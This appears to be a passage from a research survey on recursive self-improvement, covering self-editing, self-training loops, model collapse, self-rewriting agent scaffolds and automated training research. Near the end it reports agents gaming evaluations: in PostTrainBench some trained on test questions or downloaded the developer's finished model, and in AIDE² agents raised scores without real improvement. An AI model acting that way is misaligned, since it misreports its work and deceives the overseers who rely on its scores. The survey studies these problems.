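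These failures fit the explanation that the first edit removes an obstacle, such as repetition, and that the remaining problems are harder to fix by editing. Each involved only a few attempts, so they don't rule out further gains from better editors.

### Reference answers in place of gradient descent

None of the three experiments used gradient descent, but all relied on problems with known answers. The experiment with Qwen3.5-27B used 3,000 practice problems. SelfWrite used more than 13,000 each round, plus the 500 selection problems. Ling and colleagues used 3,559 practice questions for GSM8K and 5,737 for MATH-500, and they call the improvement supervised.

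Information from the answers enters the weights in two ways. Selecting one of eight candidates or the current model conveys at most log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits per round of SelfWrite, or 16 bits over its five rounds. The editor also reads the reference answers to its practice problems and can compute edits by contrasting its right and wrong answers, which can convey much more information.

Some of the edits to Qwen3.5-27B might have been possible with less outside information. The directions the model removed separated finished from unfinished answers, which it could have told apart without knowing which answers were correct. It used the reference answers to test whether the edits helped. Without that check, an edit that made the model stop early and guess would have looked like a success. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* similarly warns its editor that fewer cut-off answers do not by themselves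 mean more correct ones. None of the three preprints describes a chain in which the model had to judge its own edits.

SelfWrite also takes considerable computation. In each round, the model answers 500 fresh problems and 500 selection problems four times each, and eight candidates each answer the selection problems four times. That makes 20,000 answers per round, each up to 16,384 tokens long, in addition to the editing sessions. Reinforcement learning could use the same problems and reference answers, but none of the three preprints compares it with self-editing. It is therefore still unknown whether self-editing takes less computation than ordinary training for the same gain.

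### An experiment that would show recursion

A test for recursion has to separate how good a model is at editing from how easy the edited model is to improve. Suppose M₀ is SelfWrite's original model and M₄ is the model after four rounds. Comparing the gains in the first and fifth rounds would not be enough, because each model edits itself, so the editor and the model being edited both change between rounds. The gain in the fifth round could be smaller because the easy edits had already been made, even if M₄ was a better editor than M₀.

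A fair comparison would give both editors the same network:

1. M₀ and M₄ each edit fresh copies of M₄ in many independent sessions, with the same tools, practice problems and computing budget.
2. Both receive the same record of earlier attempts. Otherwise M₄ could do better simply because it had more notes to read.
3. A random search makes the same number of attempts, to show how much of the gain comes from selection.
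4. The researchers score every submitted edit on held-out problems and count each withdrawal as a gain of zero.

If M₄'s edits produce larger gains on average than M₀'s, the edited model is a better improver. Repeating the comparison on copies of another network would show whether M₄ had become better at editing in general.

Fan and colleagues' eight sessions gained 1.4 points on average, counting withdrawals as zero, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. If sessions in the new experiment varied as much, researchers would need about 50 per editor for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the average gain, and about 200 per editor for a 50% increase. Fan and colleagues' most successful sessions each took a few hours on a single GPU, so the version with 50 sessions per editor would take a few hundred GPU-hours, plus the time to score the edits.

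The edits so far give only a modest reason to expect a positive result. A model that runs out of tokens less often could waste fewer turns when it analyses its own weights, which would make it a slightly better editor. But that advantage would stop growing once the model finished nearly all of its reasoning. For larger gains, the edits would have to improve the skills that distinguish Qwen3.5-27B from its smaller relatives, such as designing a fair test and dropping an idea when the test contradicts it. None of the three experiments selected edits for those skills.

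## Experiments in which a model trains on its own output

Gradient descent can change every weight of a network at once, so it could improve a model far more than the small edits Qwen made to itself. But it needs training data, and in the experiments described here, the model writes most of that data.

In a typical round, the model generates many answers, a judge scores them, a program keeps those that pass, and gradient descent makes the model more likely to write similar answers. The updated model then generates the next batch. The judge can be an outside check or the model itself.

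In a well-known early example, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues had Meta's Llama 2 70B write several replies to each prompt and score its own replies out of five. They then trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring ones. When a language model compared the replies of three successive versions with GPT-4 Turbo's, it preferred theirs in 9.9%, 15.4% and 20.4% of cases. But the replies also more than doubled in length, and such judges tend to favour longer replies. *SPADE* (2026) describes the loop as improving both the model's answers and its judgements, and a long chain of self-improvement would need both.

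### The gap between generating and judging

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, and its judge passes 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge passes 36 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 75% of the kept set is right. The general rule is easiest to see in odds:

odds of being right after judging = odds before × (share of right answers passed / share of wrong answers passed)

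In the example, the odds go from 40:60 to 3:1 because the judge passes right answers 4.5 times as often as wrong ones (0.9/0.2). A judge that is no better than chance passes both at the same rate. If it passes half of each, it keeps 20 right answers and 30 wrong ones. The kept set is still 40% right, so training on it teaches the model nothing about which answers are correct.

If the judge stayed equally good, a second round would bring accuracy to 93% and a third to 98%, but this requires the judge to make its mistakes on different answers each time. If it always accepts the same wrong answers, the second round gains nothing. After the first round, the model writes only answers that the judge accepts, so the judge passes all of them, including the quarter that are wrong.

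Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much models can gain from judging their own answers. They sampled 128 answers per question from models of several families and had each model grade its own answers. Their measure, the generation–verification gap, is the accuracy of the answers kept after grading minus the accuracy of all the answers. In the example above, it is 35 percentage points. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had no gap, or a negative one, under nearly every grading method. With some methods, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with the compute used in pre-training.

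The gap also varied by task. On factual questions it stayed below one point in Qwen-2 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. A model that never learned a fact can't recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, which are easier to check than to solve, the largest Qwen-2 model had a gap of 17.0 points although it solved only 8.8% of the puzzles. The smaller models could not check the puzzles well enough to gain anything.

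When Song and colleagues repeated the loop on GSM8K, the gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds in models of all sizes, from 7 to 72 billion weights. Part of the smaller models' first-round gain came from learning the required answer format. The models' answers also became less varied. The models were more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts, but less likely to solve it within many. The researchers suspect that the judge rejected rare correct answers and that the models settled on wrong ones.

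### What a closed loop can and cannot add

A theorem called the data processing inequality seems to rule out self-improvement without an outside check. Let X be a fact about the world, Y the network's weights and Z the text that the network writes. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I(X; Z) measures how much Z reveals about X. However much the model writes, its text contains no more information about the world than its weights already did. A model that has never seen the result of an election cannot find it out by writing about elections.

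An outside check gives the kept text a second source of information about the world, so the inequality no longer limits the loop in this way. Without such a check the limit holds, but it applies to information and ignores computation. For example, the number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so the factors add no information in this sense, but someone who needs them still has to compute them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of how much structure a learner with limited compute can extract from data, and computation alone can increase that amount.

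Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, apply this idea to self-training. Setting a problem is often easier than solving it. For example, a model can multiply two primes, set the product as a factoring problem and keep the primes as the answer, even if it couldn't factor the product itself. But problems that are too easy teach the model nothing, and problems that are too hard look like noise to it.

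AlphaZero shows how much a system can gain by computing consequences. The rules of Go fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, yet no computer can work through all the possible games. AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability p for each move and a prediction v of the result. A search then uses the network to explore hundreds of continuations and produces better probabilities, π. At the end of the game, the rules determine the result z. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, training reduces

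(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The network thus learns to choose, without search, moves that it previously needed a search to find, and the next search starts from a better network. Search raised the rating of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, from 3,055 to 5,185. AlphaZero trained this way for 700,000 steps. Each stronger network also produced better training data for its successor, so in a narrow sense AlphaZero became better at improving itself. It could learn only what follows from the rules of the game.

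*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar explanation for language models, called sharpening. A model can easily calculate the probability it assigns to a complete answer, but finding the most probable answer can be very hard. Suppose a model starts with method A 60% of the time and method B 40% of the time. Method A leads to four different answers equally often, so each has an overall probability of 15%. Method B leads to one particular answer nine times out of ten, so that answer has a probability of 36%. A program that always takes the most likely next step chooses A and misses the most likely answer.

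Sampling 50 answers and keeping the one to which the model assigned the highest probability often raised accuracy. Training on the kept answers then let the model produce better answers without the extra sampling. However, the original model has to give good answers often enough for sampling to find them. An answer with a probability of one in a million takes about a million attempts to find. This process, called sharpening, also stops helping once the model gives its most probable answer every time.

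### Loops with an outside check

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a method developed at MIT that trains a model to write better training data. The model reads a passage and lists the passage's implications. SEAL fine-tunes the model on this list, then asks it questions about the passage without showing the passage again. It uses the scores to choose which lists the model should learn to imitate. The passages and reference answers come from people, so SEAL still needs human-made data.

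Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before training on the passages. Training on a passage alone raised this to 33.5%, and adding implications that the original model wrote raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of training to write better implications, the model reached 47.0%, slightly more than with implications from OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1 (46.3%). The two rounds roughly doubled the gain over the starting score, from 7.0 to 14.3 percentage points.

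This is some of the best evidence for recursion, because the trained model had become better at producing its own next update. But the skill was narrow, and further rounds produced smaller gains. When updates for many passages were applied one after another, the model gradually forgot the earlier passages. Testing is also slow, at 30 to 45 seconds per update.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for human-made problems by having one model both propose and solve programming tasks. In each task, the model predicts a program's output, finds an input that produces a given output, or writes a program that fits several examples. A Python interpreter runs the programs and checks the answers. The reward for proposing a task is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed, except that the reward is zero if every attempt fails. The model therefore learns to propose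 tasks that it can solve only occasionally. Its only starting example was a program that returns its input unchanged.

Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score in coding and mathematics rose from 40.2% to 50.4%. Most of the gain came from mathematics, where its score rose from 23.9% to 39.1% without training on any mathematics problems. Related models with 3 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7 and 13.2 points. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while the larger two kept improving. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 when trained on human-made problems.

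*The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) tests whether the chain itself helps. Qwen3-4B wrote short Lua programs and predicted four times what each would print. Programs it got wrong at least once went into a pool, together with the Lua interpreter's output. After each round, Schröder trained a fresh copy of the original model on the whole pool, which grew from 300 programs to 900 and then 2,100. The resulting model wrote the next programs.

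On 2,340 new test programs, accuracy rose from 8.3% to 8.7% after the first round, 13.8% after the second and 16.7% after the third. The gains accumulated, but each was modest for the amount of data. The second round added about 8 points per 1,000 new programs, and the third added about 2. The last model still made mistakes on about half of the programs it proposed, so the supply of problems had not run out.

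For comparison, Schröder had the original model propose all 2,100 programs and trained it on them in a single run, after which it reached 14.6%. The chain's advantage of 2.1 points is too small to distinguish from chance, so most of the gain seems to come from having more checked examples, whichever version proposed them. The paper is a company preprint by a single author, but it includes this control, which most self-training papers lack. The same loop produced no gain on larger programming tasks or for an agent with 27 billion weights.

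### Loops in which the model votes on its own answers

R-Zero, from Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, has no outside check. It makes two copies of a model, a Challenger that sets questions and a Solver that answers them, and *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) describes how each stays fixed while the other trains. The Solver answers every question several times, and its most common answer serves as the correct one. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the Challenger's reward, as *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) gives it, is

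1 − 2|p − ½|

"R-Zero: Self-Evolving Reasoning LLM from Zero Data" trains two copies of the same base model, one to write questions and the other to answer them. The copy that writes questions earns a reward based on how often the other copy's repeated answers to a question agree. This reward is highest when exactly half of the answers agree and zero when all of them do. The copy that answers then trains on the questions, using its own most common answer to each as the correct one. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose by 6.49 points on mathematics tests and by 7.54 on general reasoning tests.

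Voting can help because the majority answer is often more accurate than a single answer. If a model is right 60% of the time on a question with two options, the majority of 11 independent answers is right about 75% of the time. At 40%, the majority is right only about 25% of the time, and training on the majority answers makes the model worse. R-Zero rewards the Challenger for questions on which the Solver's answers are split, where a vote is least reliable.

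*Learning What to Practice* (2026) measured this problem in a similar loop. People checked the answers to 200 generated questions in each round. The majority answers were correct 83% of the time in the first round, but only 65% in the fifth. The paper's method, DiagEvo, keeps a record of why the solver made mistakes, uses it to guide practice, and filters out doubtful labels. It kept improving for two more rounds than the unguided loop, then also declined.

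Access to outside sources doesn't guarantee a long chain of improvements either. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a question writer and a solver that can both use an external search system. *π-Play* (2026) adds a teacher to such a loop and compares the results with those of *Dr. Zero*. In its experiments, most of the gain came in the first round, and one model's total score fell from 250 to 249.7 after the second.

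Some loops instead train a model to make its answers indistinguishable from human examples. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) does this for spreadsheet formulas. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) explains that such loops level off because the model has nothing left to learn from the comparison once its answers match the examples.

| Loop | What decides which answers count | Course of the gains |
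|---|---|---|
| Self-grading on GSM8K, Song and colleagues | The model's own grades | Gap close to zero after 2 or 3 rounds |
| Spreadsheet formulas, *FormulaSPIN* | Reference formulas | Small after round 3 or 4 |
| General questions, *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* | Example answers | Level off after round 3 of 6 |
| Unguided loop, *Learning What to Practice* | Majority vote | 69.5% in round 3, 68.0% in round 7 |
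| DiagEvo, *Learning What to Practice* | Majority vote, filtered | 72.3% in round 5, 71.4% in round 7 |
| SEAL, Zweiger and colleagues | Human reference answers | Diminishing after round 2 |
| Lua programs, Schröder | Lua interpreter | Still rising in round 3, the last |

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better when given one attempt, but the original models usually overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds of attempts. The researchers concluded that the training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, and that it narrows the range of solutions the model tries. Song and colleagues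 had seen the same narrowing in self-training.

Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead of the original at every number of attempts. Mingjie Liu's team at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks, and it learned to solve some puzzles that the original model had failed in every attempt. Experiments with short training on familiar mathematics may therefore understate what reinforcement learning can add.

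The distinction also matters less for long problems. A model that gets each step right half the time completes a ten-step problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. The model could already do each step, but it now completes the whole solution often enough to use it, and perhaps to build on it in the next round.

Another difficulty is that some models improve even when the rewards are random or wrong. Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding answers that matched deliberately wrong labels raised the score by 24.1 points, compared with 29.1 for correct labels. Random and wrong rewards often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models.

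Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to Qwen's existing tendency to reason by writing Python code without running it. Qwen often does this, and its answers are more accurate when it does. The training method limits updates in a way that favours frequent behaviour, so even random rewards strengthened the tendency. Mingqi Wu and colleagues (2025) also suggested that Qwen's training data had included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of them. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards led to steady improvement.

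Gains by Qwen models in mathematics are therefore weak evidence that the models learned anything from a self-training loop. Llama's gain of 3.2 points with Absolute Zero is probably a better guide to that loop's value than the Qwen model's 10.2. R-Zero has some support outside the Qwen family, as its project page reports a gain of 3.65 points in general reasoning for OctoThinker-3B. The Lua experiment also used Qwen, but its first round added almost nothing, and a gain from formatting or an old habit would probably have appeared straight away.

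### Model collapse

Training on generated text that hasn't been checked for quality can make a model steadily worse. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported this effect, which they called model collapse, in a chain of small language models, each trained on text written by the previous one. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

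Models trained on their predecessors' output degrade partly because each one learns from a finite sample. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words, and each model learns word frequencies from only 1,000 words written by its predecessor. The probability that a given sample lacks the word is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%. Once a model has learned that the word never occurs, no later model can recover it. Rare words and ideas disappear first, and errors in the remaining frequencies build up.

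Keeping the original data largely prevents this. In the *Nature* experiment, mixing 10% of the original text into each generation's training data greatly reduced the damage. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared two approaches, replacing the data every round and adding new generated data to everything collected before. For a simple linear model, they showed that the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if the data are replaced, but never exceeds π²/6 ≈ 1.64 times its first-round value if the data accumulate. Experiments with language models showed the same contrast.

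A chain can thus avoid collapse without new human data, as long as it keeps the human data it started with. A reliable judge further protects the chain by removing errors before the next model learns them. Avoiding collapse only keeps the model from getting worse, though, and does not by itself improve it.

### Which domains allow long chains

Games such as Go allow long chains of self-improvement because their rules determine the winner as accurately between experts as between beginners. A model that plays against itself also doesn't run out of problems, since it always faces an equally strong opponent as it improves. Winning is the actual goal, so the model can't score well without becoming good at the game.

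In formal mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a proof, even one that no person could have found. DeepMind's AlphaProof trained by trying to prove or disprove millions of formal statements, and solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. But a proof checker does not measure whether theorems are worth proving, so a system could keep proving useless ones. Someone also has to translate ordinary problems into formal statements without changing their meaning.

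Running a program reliably shows what it prints, which is enough to check answers to the tasks in Absolute Zero. It is harder to check whether a program does what its users need, because tests cover only some of its possible inputs. Liu and colleagues also note a problem with Absolute Zero's proposer, which sets the tasks: it tended towards trivial programs that return their input. They argue that for a chain of improvement to last, the proposer and judge must improve along with the solver, the model's capacity must grow, and new material must come from outside.

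When a model has to rely on its own judgement, as in much writing and planning, self-training has usually stopped helping after a few rounds. A better judge could extend the chain, but someone would first have to show that its judgements were better and not just more confident. Training on its own output is also not enough for a model to discover new facts about the world. It can work out the consequences of what it knows and decide which experiment to run, but then it has to wait for the result. A Go program can finish thousands of games in the time a chemist needs for one reaction. If every result takes weeks, the chain will be short even with a perfect check.

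## Experiments in which AI rewrites scaffolds and training code

A language model that can barely interpret a large network's weights can still rewrite its own scaffold or its successors' training code, then run the new version to see whether it works better.

### Scaffolds that rewrite themselves

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built an early example around OpenAI's GPT-4. Their scaffold is a short program called an improver. It takes a solution s to some task, a function u that scores solutions, and a language model L, and it returns what should be a better solution:

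s′ = I(u, s, L)

The original improver simply asked GPT-4 for several new versions of s and returned the one with the highest score. But an improver is also a piece of code, so it can take the place of s. Its score û is then the average score of the solutions it produces on a set of practice tasks. Each round runs

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

so every improver writes its own successor.

In the main task, a program sees strings of ten bits, each labeled by whether a hidden subset of its positions contains an odd or even number of 1s. A few labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the labels of new strings. GPT-4's improvers got better at this on average over three rounds, using standard search methods such as simulated annealing. An improver from the fourth round also did better than the original on five other tasks. On one of them, finding values that satisfy a list of logical conditions,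 the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%. With the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral in place of GPT-4, the improvers got worse.

Zelikman and colleagues do not call this full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes. They also warn that an improver can do better on other tasks without being better at improving itself.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* applies the idea to a complete coding agent, a language model with tools for reading, writing and running code. The first agent had only two tools, for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 iterations, a fixed program picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The agent uses the logs of its own test runs to propose a new feature, then writes it into its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code. The agent can't change the language model, the archive or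 the rule for choosing parents.

Testing every version thoroughly would take a lot of computation, so each new agent first attempts only 10 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and only the leading agents go on to 200. The best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original. It had learned to view files a few lines at a time and to make several attempts at a problem before choosing one. Twice in its ancestry, an agent scored below its parent, so a system that kept only improvements would have abandoned that line.

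The system chose its best agent using the same tasks, which inflates the score somewhat. But the improved code also helped with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model which the search had not used. With that model, the original agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, a separate benchmark in several programming languages, the improved agent scored 28.9% and the original scored 14.2%. The system therefore passes the gain test. The run took about two weeks and produced an agent roughly as good as the best open-source one designed by people, but worse than the best closed-source ones.

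### Seven rewrites in eight days

A coding agent's score is only an indirect measure of how well it would do AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) measured performance on research tasks directly. Its system, AIDE², built by the company Weco AI, uses two agents. A research agent, running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, within a fixed budget. A rewriting agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, edits the research agent's code.

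The research agent sees one set of scores while it works. The software then grades each rewrite on hidden data and keeps it only if its grade beats the best so far. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites had better visible scores, so the hidden data changed which rewrites were kept.

In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which its engineers developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two of the seven rewrites came in the first six attempts, the other five came in the next 79, and none came in the last 14. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites.

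Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agents on four benchmarks that had not influenced the run. The ranges are one standard error:

| Benchmark | Original agent | After seven rewrites | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| Machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| Machine-learning research code (FML-Bench) | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |
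| Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The rewritten agent beat the original on all four. It was clearly ahead of the human-built agent only in the programming contests. In weather forecasting its lead was large, but each agent had only three runs and the human-built agent's results varied widely.

Much of the change was routine engineering. The original agent put its entire history into most prompts, while the final version uses a short summary. By the end of a run, this made prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks, which leaves money for more attempts. The final version also spreads its attempts over five strategies instead of always refining its best solution.

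On some tasks, a better scaffold can improve results as much as a better model. In the programming contests, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the rewritten agent and a larger budget, while Anthropic's much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the original agent. But in the machine-learning competitions, the rewrites made no measurable difference to Fable 5's results.

One of the edits repaired a scoring script that had failed every test case whenever a single case crashed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system fixed the test rather than exploiting it, but the repair may account for part of the rise in the grade. The agents could also affect how the software scored them, which Wu and colleagues wanted to rule out with their statistical version of the Gödel machine. On a separate set of tasks, the share of cases in which the agent raised its score without a matching real improvement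 fell from 55% to 32%.

### Whether the rewritten agents are better improvers

*Darwin Gödel Machine* includes a control in which the original agent made every edit. The control's scores rose at first but soon levelled off, while the full system kept improving. This is fairly good evidence that the improved agents were better at making further improvements, plausibly because an agent with better tools for editing files can use them on its own code.

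The comparison is not exact, because the two versions build different archives and so edit different agents. The system also uses an agent's own score to predict how good its descendants will be. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a later system called the Huxley-Gödel Machine instead guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This suggests that an agent's own score is not a reliable predictor.

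AIDE² provides weaker evidence of recursion than its title suggests. The human-built agent proposed every rewrite in the eight-day run, so the improver never changed and the run does not pass the recursion test. The run is a chain, because each successful rewrite becomes the starting point for the next, and Srikanth and colleagues call it recursive self-improvement for that reason.

Srikanth and colleagues tested recursion in a separate experiment, which they call an ignition test. They used the research agent produced by the fifth successful rewrite as the rewriting agent and compared it with the human-built one. Both started from the same code, and each had three runs of 50 attempts to improve it. The average final grades were 0.780 for the new agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The new agent approached its final level after about 20 attempts, compared with about 40 for the human-built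 agent, but they consider three runs too few to draw a conclusion.

The experiment compared the new agent with a strong human-built one, so even a clear result would not have shown that the rewrites had made the agent a better improver. That would have required a comparison with the original research agent. All of these runs also finished close to 0.78. That may be the limit for Gemini 3 Flash on these tasks with any scaffold, or the easy improvements may have run out.

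*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that self-revision can keep accelerating only if the set of changes an agent can reach grows, and must otherwise level off. New tools might enlarge that set even when the model stays frozen. The paper finds that coding by AI agents levels off, but so did the work of human programmers before they had AI tools. The levelling-off therefore doesn't prove that the agents had run out of reachable changes.

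### Faster training

Changes to training code, unlike changes to a scaffold, help only models trained afterwards. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the best-known case of an AI system speeding up the training of its successors. The system keeps a database of programs, uses Gemini models to write modified versions, scores them automatically and starts further changes from the best.

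AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, which made one important kernel (a low-level routine that runs on the chips) 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average, and it sped up another kernel by up to 32.5%.

The difference between 23% and 1% follows from how little of the training time the kernel takes up. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times as fast, the total time falls by

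f · (1 − 1/s)

With s = 1.23 and a total saving of 1%, f is about 5%. Even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would therefore have saved only about 5% of the training time. Larger savings require improving many parts of the process or using a better training method.

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch searches more broadly, although on a much smaller model. A coding agent edits the training code, runs a short training session, and keeps the edit if the model's error falls. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in a project where people had been competing to speed up the same kind of training. That round cut the time from 1.80 hours to 1.65, a gain of about 8% that depended partly on human work.

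People had also been improving this code quickly. Between 29 January and 5 February 2026, changes credited to Karpathy cut the training time from 3.04 to 2.76 hours, or 9%. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy estimated that the cost of training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a 1% saving equals four days of ordinary progress and an 11% saving about six and a half weeks. The comparison is rough because the fall in cost also reflects better and cheaper chips.

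METR (2026) treats the AlphaEvolve and autoresearch results as anecdotes and proposes comparing agents with human progress on public challenges. One such challenge is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. The company Prime Intellect had agents work on one version of it, using about 10,000 training runs. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new human records to build on.

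### Why a 1% saving does not compound into much

A reduction in training time can lead to faster progress in two ways. Researchers may go on to find more reductions of the same size, or the process may be recursive, with the shorter training time speeding up their search for the next reduction.

Suppose training a model takes 100 days. A single 1% saving cuts this to 99 days, and later runs keep that saving but gain nothing further from it. If researchers instead save 1% of the remaining time in each of nine rounds, training time falls to 100 × 0.99⁹ = 91.4 days.

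Now suppose that the search for savings speeds up exactly as much as training does, which is generous because researchers also spend time thinking, writing code and waiting for other computations. In the first round, training takes 100 days and the search finds a saving of 1%, or one day. In the second round, the search works 100/99 times as fast and finds a saving of 1/99 of the remaining 99 days, which is again one day. After nine such rounds, training takes 91 days, less than half a day shorter than if every round had saved 1%.

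The same calculation with larger savings gives a very different picture:

| Saving in the first round | Training time after that round only | After nine rounds, search no faster | After nine rounds, search speeds up with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 days | 91.4 days | 91 days |
| 5% | 95 days | 63.0 days | 55 days |
| 11% | 89 days | 35.0 days | 1 day |

The bottom row, which looks like an intelligence explosion, assumes that savings never get harder to find. Neither autoresearch nor AIDE² supports that assumption. Autoresearch found less in its second round, even with human ideas to draw on, and AIDE² needed more and more attempts per successful rewrite.

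AlphaEvolve may contribute more to the next round by saving engineers time. Google DeepMind writes that it cuts kernel optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. This speeds up only that part of the search. If optimising kernels takes up 5% of a research team's time, automating it completely makes the team about 5% faster.

### Agents that train other models

Some of the most useful benchmarks for recursion test agents on the work that would eventually produce their successors. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent a base model (one that has only been pre-trained) and ten hours on a single H100 GPU to make it do well on one of seven tests. These cover mathematics, science, coding, function calling (writing correctly formatted requests to other programs), creative writing and health advice. The human baseline is the version of each model that its developer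 trained to follow instructions.

When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best agent averaged 23.2% over four base models, compared with 51.1% for the developers' versions. Newer agents do much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, working in OpenAI's Codex tool, raised the score of one of those models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, from 4.52% to 36.48% by training it further. Alibaba's own version scored 44.81%, so GPT-5.6 Sol achieved about 79% of the developers' improvement.

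It beat them on function calling, 93.5% to 84.0%, but scored only 13.57% on creative writing, where Alibaba's version scored 49.2%. A program can check whether a function call is correct, so an agent can easily tell whether its training worked.

The comparison is unfair to both sides. Alibaba trained one model to do everything, whereas the agent can train a separate copy for every test. But the agent gets only ten hours on one GPU, far less computation than a developer can use. *PostTrainBench* also reports that some agents cheated by training on the test questions or downloading the developer's finished model instead of training their own.

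These results show that agents can carry out a standard part of AI development and improve quickly at it. This is not yet recursive self-improvement, because the models the agents train are far smaller and weaker than the agents themselves.

### Research without a score to improve

All of these systems try to improve a score that a program can compute. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents have beaten human baselines on several tasks scored this way, including the NanoGPT speedrun. The paper examines whether agents can also do research when nobody has specified what to measure.

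They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other asked how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of prepaid API credit, additional credit for GPUs and full web access to write a paper on each. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

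The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. This surprised Kirgis's collaborators. Of the 11 who answered, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

Both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to those of the original researchers, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the tabular model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. When automatic reviewers criticised the papers, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research.

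Two cases are too few to establish how often agents fail. If agents could write an acceptable paper half the time, they would still fail twice in a row one time in four. By the usual 95% standard, two failures rule out only success rates above about 78%. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. No human researchers attempted the task in the same six days, and the original researchers had worked on their questions for months.

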